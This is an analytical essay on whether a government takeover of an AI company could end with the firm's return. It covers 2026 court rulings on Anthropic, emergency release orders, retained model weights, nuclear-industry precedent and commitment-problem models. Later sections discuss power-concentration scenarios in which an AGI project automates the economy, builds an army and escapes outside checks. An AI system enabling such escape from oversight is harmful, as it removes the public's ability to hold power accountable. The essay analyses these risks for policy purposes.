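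On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. The government had given up its main security argument, that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the military installed them. Lin also noted that right after taking these measures, the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that they were "very close".

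The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the case depended on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers those who might "manipulate" a system or "deny" its use. Two judges held that these words don't imply malice, so a company's actions can make it a risk whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant saboteurs and spies. In her view, the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive.

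Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces if a vendor it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable concern for a commander, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from another vendor, and Lin had no objection to that.

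As of mid-November, the appeals court's decision stood, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court's reading creates a particular danger for owners who have regained control of an AI firm. Suppose the military comes to rely on the firm's model during the takeover, and the owners later decline to renew the military's contract or want to restrict some uses. Officials might then call the refusal a way of "denying" a system to the military and designate the firm a risk. Facing the loss of every customer that works with the Pentagon, the firm might do much of what government directors would have ordered, even without any on its board.

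The appeals court's earlier decision in the case also suggests how judges might treat an owner who asks them to enforce an exit date in a crisis. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An AI firm's owners would have nearly the same financial interest at stake. The steel companies won in wartime in 1952, but in that case no statute authorized the president's seizure of the mills.

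### Whether orders make ownership unnecessary

If the government can stop a release by letter, it has less reason to own the company. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides when the strongest models come out, even though the president's June executive order disclaimed any licensing. On June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad launch in July.

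Emergency orders could make an exit from ownership easier to promise. In the earlier example, the government stayed in a crisis because control was worth 10 to it and it would lose only 5 by breaking its promise. Suppose that emergency orders alone could get it 7 of that 10. Keeping the firm would then add only 3, less than the 5 it would lose, so the government would leave even in a crisis. The owner's claim was worth 76 out of 100 when the government left only in calm times, so the owner is better off now if the returned firm, still subject to emergency orders, is worth more than that. It may well be worth less if buyers think officials will hold back every second model.

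The argument works best for a government that mainly wants to keep dangerous models off the market. An export-control letter can make a lab withdraw a model, but it can't make the lab build a better one, move its researchers to a military project, or pay dividends. So a government that took over a lab to win a race with China, or to collect the profits, would still value the shares. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went further than the letter, because it would have forced Anthropic to provide a service. But an official can more easily force a company to hand over a finished model than to come up with good ideas for the next one.

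The argument also depends on the orders surviving in court. A Just Security analysis of the June executive order predicts that judges would immediately block any licensing system without a plausible basis in statute. A court victory for the labs could make the government less likely to give up ownership, because without the power to give orders it would have more reason to keep its shares.

Owners also can't judge what they would be getting back if they don't know the rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress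 to overrule the president. Such a law would both limit re-entry by order and set terms for it. It might also make such orders more common, since officials would no longer have to worry about their legal basis.

### What the government cannot hand back

Even a government that wants to restore a firm completely can't undo what it has learned. It can return every share and still have a copy of the model weights. The copy loses value as newer models appear, but officials could keep training it, and for the first year it might be almost as good as anything the firm could sell. The owners could hardly check whether the government had deleted its copy, so a more realistic contract might let the government keep the copy openly, limit how the copy is used, and require the government to pay for a license.

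Classified findings are another problem. During a takeover, government scientists may discover that a model can help design a weapon, or that it has a weakness that lets outsiders control it. The firm's engineers would need security clearances to read the results, and the owners might get back a model without knowing what was wrong with it. In June, Anthropic complained that the letter ordering it to withdraw its models gave no details of the security concern. Secrecy after an exit could endanger the public as well as the owners, because the firm might release a model that officials knew was dangerous.

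Some of the firm's engineers will also have moved to government laboratories, and some officials will have learned how to run an AI lab. This makes a second takeover easier than the first. Suppose the government's losses from lawsuits, delays and departing staff are 8 in the first takeover and would be only 3 in the second. If a crisis that makes control worth more than 8 comes once every ten years on average, and one that makes it worth more than 3 comes every four years, the owners' expected wait is ten years for the first takeover and four for the second.

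The history of atomic energy shows how a government can open a technology to private companies while keeping the most important parts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly, and the government owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. The act also created a category of secrets called restricted data, which can cover information about atomic weapons and nuclear material even if a private scientist discovers it, so that in principle an idea could be secret as soon as the scientist had it.

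In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors if they got a license. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. The government kept its uranium enrichment business until 1998. It never gave up weapons, and restricted data is still a legal category. Companies could thus generate electricity, but the government kept the parts that mattered most for military power.

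Congress passed the 1954 law partly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would lead in nuclear power. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 had also ended the American monopoly, which made the government more willing to share the technology. The law did not fulfil an earlier promise, because no private owners in 1946 had expected to get an atomic industry back. Nor did an expiry date force Congress to act.

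A government takeover of an AI firm could end in a similar division. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a government might return the right to sell the safer version and keep control of the other. It could then call the firm private again. But a lab that has the weights can remove the safeguards, whereas changing a few settings can't turn a reactor into a bomb. The government would therefore have a reason to keep guarding the firm's computers, and the owners would get back something closer to a license to sell the safer version than control of the company.

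### When those who enforce the promise grow weaker

So far, the owners, Congress and the courts have been about as powerful on the exit date as at the start of the takeover. Control of advanced AI might change that. A government with the best models could write better legal arguments than its opponents, monitor those opponents more closely, identify wavering legislators, and depend less on taxpayers or skilled workers. During the takeover, it would therefore gain more reason to stay and find it easier to break its promise.

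The table uses the earlier symbols, with b for the value of staying and c for the cost of breaking the promise.

| Time since takeover | Value of staying (b) | Cost of breaking the promise (c) | What the government does if the exit date is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | Leaves |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | Leaves |
| 2 years | 6 | 6 | Leaves |
| 3 years | 8 | 4 | Stays |

In this example, a two-year promise holds, but a three-year promise is worthless from the day the government makes it, even if no new crisis occurs before the exit date.

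Political scientists have worked out the consequences for wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two countries would fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that a country growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a country growing weaker may attack now, while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argued that the same mechanism lies behind many failures to reach a deal, and that it operates only when there is a large and rapid shift in power.

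In a takeover, the side growing weaker is Congress, the owners and anyone else who might make the government leave. Suppose that control of the firm from next year on is worth 100. If Congress and the owners force a confrontation now, they have a 60 percent chance of winning and lose 10 in the fight either way, so they can expect 50. If they wait a year, their chance falls to 20 percent, and after the same loss they can expect only 10. The government would have to give them at least 40 now to make waiting worthwhile.

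The government may not have 40 to give. If everything it can hand over this year, such as cash and a few board seats, is worth only 15, no deal is possible today. Promising to hand over the rest next year won't help, because by then the government will have little reason to keep the promise. The opponents should therefore fight now, even though both sides would prefer a bargain. They might sue on the first day, refuse to hand over the weights, or block a takeover that the emergency called for.

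The comparison with war is weaker for a takeover because Congress, the courts and the owners don't act as one, and many of them may not notice they are losing influence until it is too late. The officials running the firm are also divided, and some would want the law obeyed. An early confrontation is therefore less likely than in Fearon's argument, but the promise is no safer, since a divided opposition may miss its best chance to act.

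### A project that nobody can make leave

Forethought describes the extreme version in its note on AGI and world government. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose instructions the system follows when its written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AGI then quickly led to far more capable systems, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing the models, but only if it chose to.

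According to the note, a private company is the least likely kind of project to rule the world, because its government has far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over. A government that takes over an AI firm removes that check, since no higher authority at home can take over the government. Other countries could still threaten war or cut off chipmaking supplies, but they would more likely ask for access to the weights than for the firm's return to its American shareholders.

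Forethought thinks a company's chief executive or largest shareholders could become unaccountable rulers. It also thinks companies lack democratic governments' legitimacy and experience in restraining political power, so it does not conclude that companies should keep control. If it is right, making the government give up control just as AI becomes this powerful might be a mistake. Public control with strong checks could be better, but the owners want a promise that the government will leave.

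Rivals might catch up before any of this happens. Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb only four years after the American one, and AI models lose their lead much faster. Anthropic's testing showed that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government in June. That was one narrow test and does not show that the models were equally capable overall. But a government only a few months ahead can't ignore everyone else, and controlling one firm becomes less valuable as others catch up.

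Competition helps the owners less if all the rivals are abroad. Officials would point to China's progress as a reason to keep control, and a Chinese lab has no interest in whether Americans get their shares back. Domestic rivals are more useful because they have the skill to expose abuses and can sell equally good AI to Congress, the courts and the press. Those checks would remain if the government took over one lab, but not if it merged all the leading labs into a single project.

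Another reply is that the checks can be built into the project from the beginning. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests letting many companies adapt and sell a central project's models, publishing more about what the models can do, and barring the project from activities such as lobbying or buying media companies. These measures would keep outsiders from falling so far behind, but the note argues that they are less reliable than having several projects. A competitor has to sell its best model to survive, while a monopoly that sells its best model as a matter of policy can change the policy. The note tentatively concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

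Checks that do not depend on later goodwill would hold up better. Before a takeover begins, Congress could require that judges, congressional committees and an independent laboratory get each new model on the same day as the officials running the firm. In the example, this might keep the opponents' chance of winning at 50 percent after a year instead of 20. They would then lose only 10 by waiting, which the government could make up for with the 15 it has to offer. Officials could still break the access rule, but they would have to do it early, while the others were strong enough to respond.

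Progress may also be too slow for one project to dominate. Forethought lists this possibility, in which bottlenecks slow AI research, economic effects take time, and governments adjust. It considers a very rapid rise in capabilities fairly likely but says nobody knows how fast or concentrated it would be, or how long it would last. In Powell's terms, a slow shift allows a series of small deals, and the government could still keep to an exit date several years away.

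When a takeover begins, officials won't know which of these cases they are in. If Congress sets a short term and progress turns out to be slow, it can renew the takeover with another vote. But if progress is fast, by the end of a long term there may be nobody left who can make the government leave.
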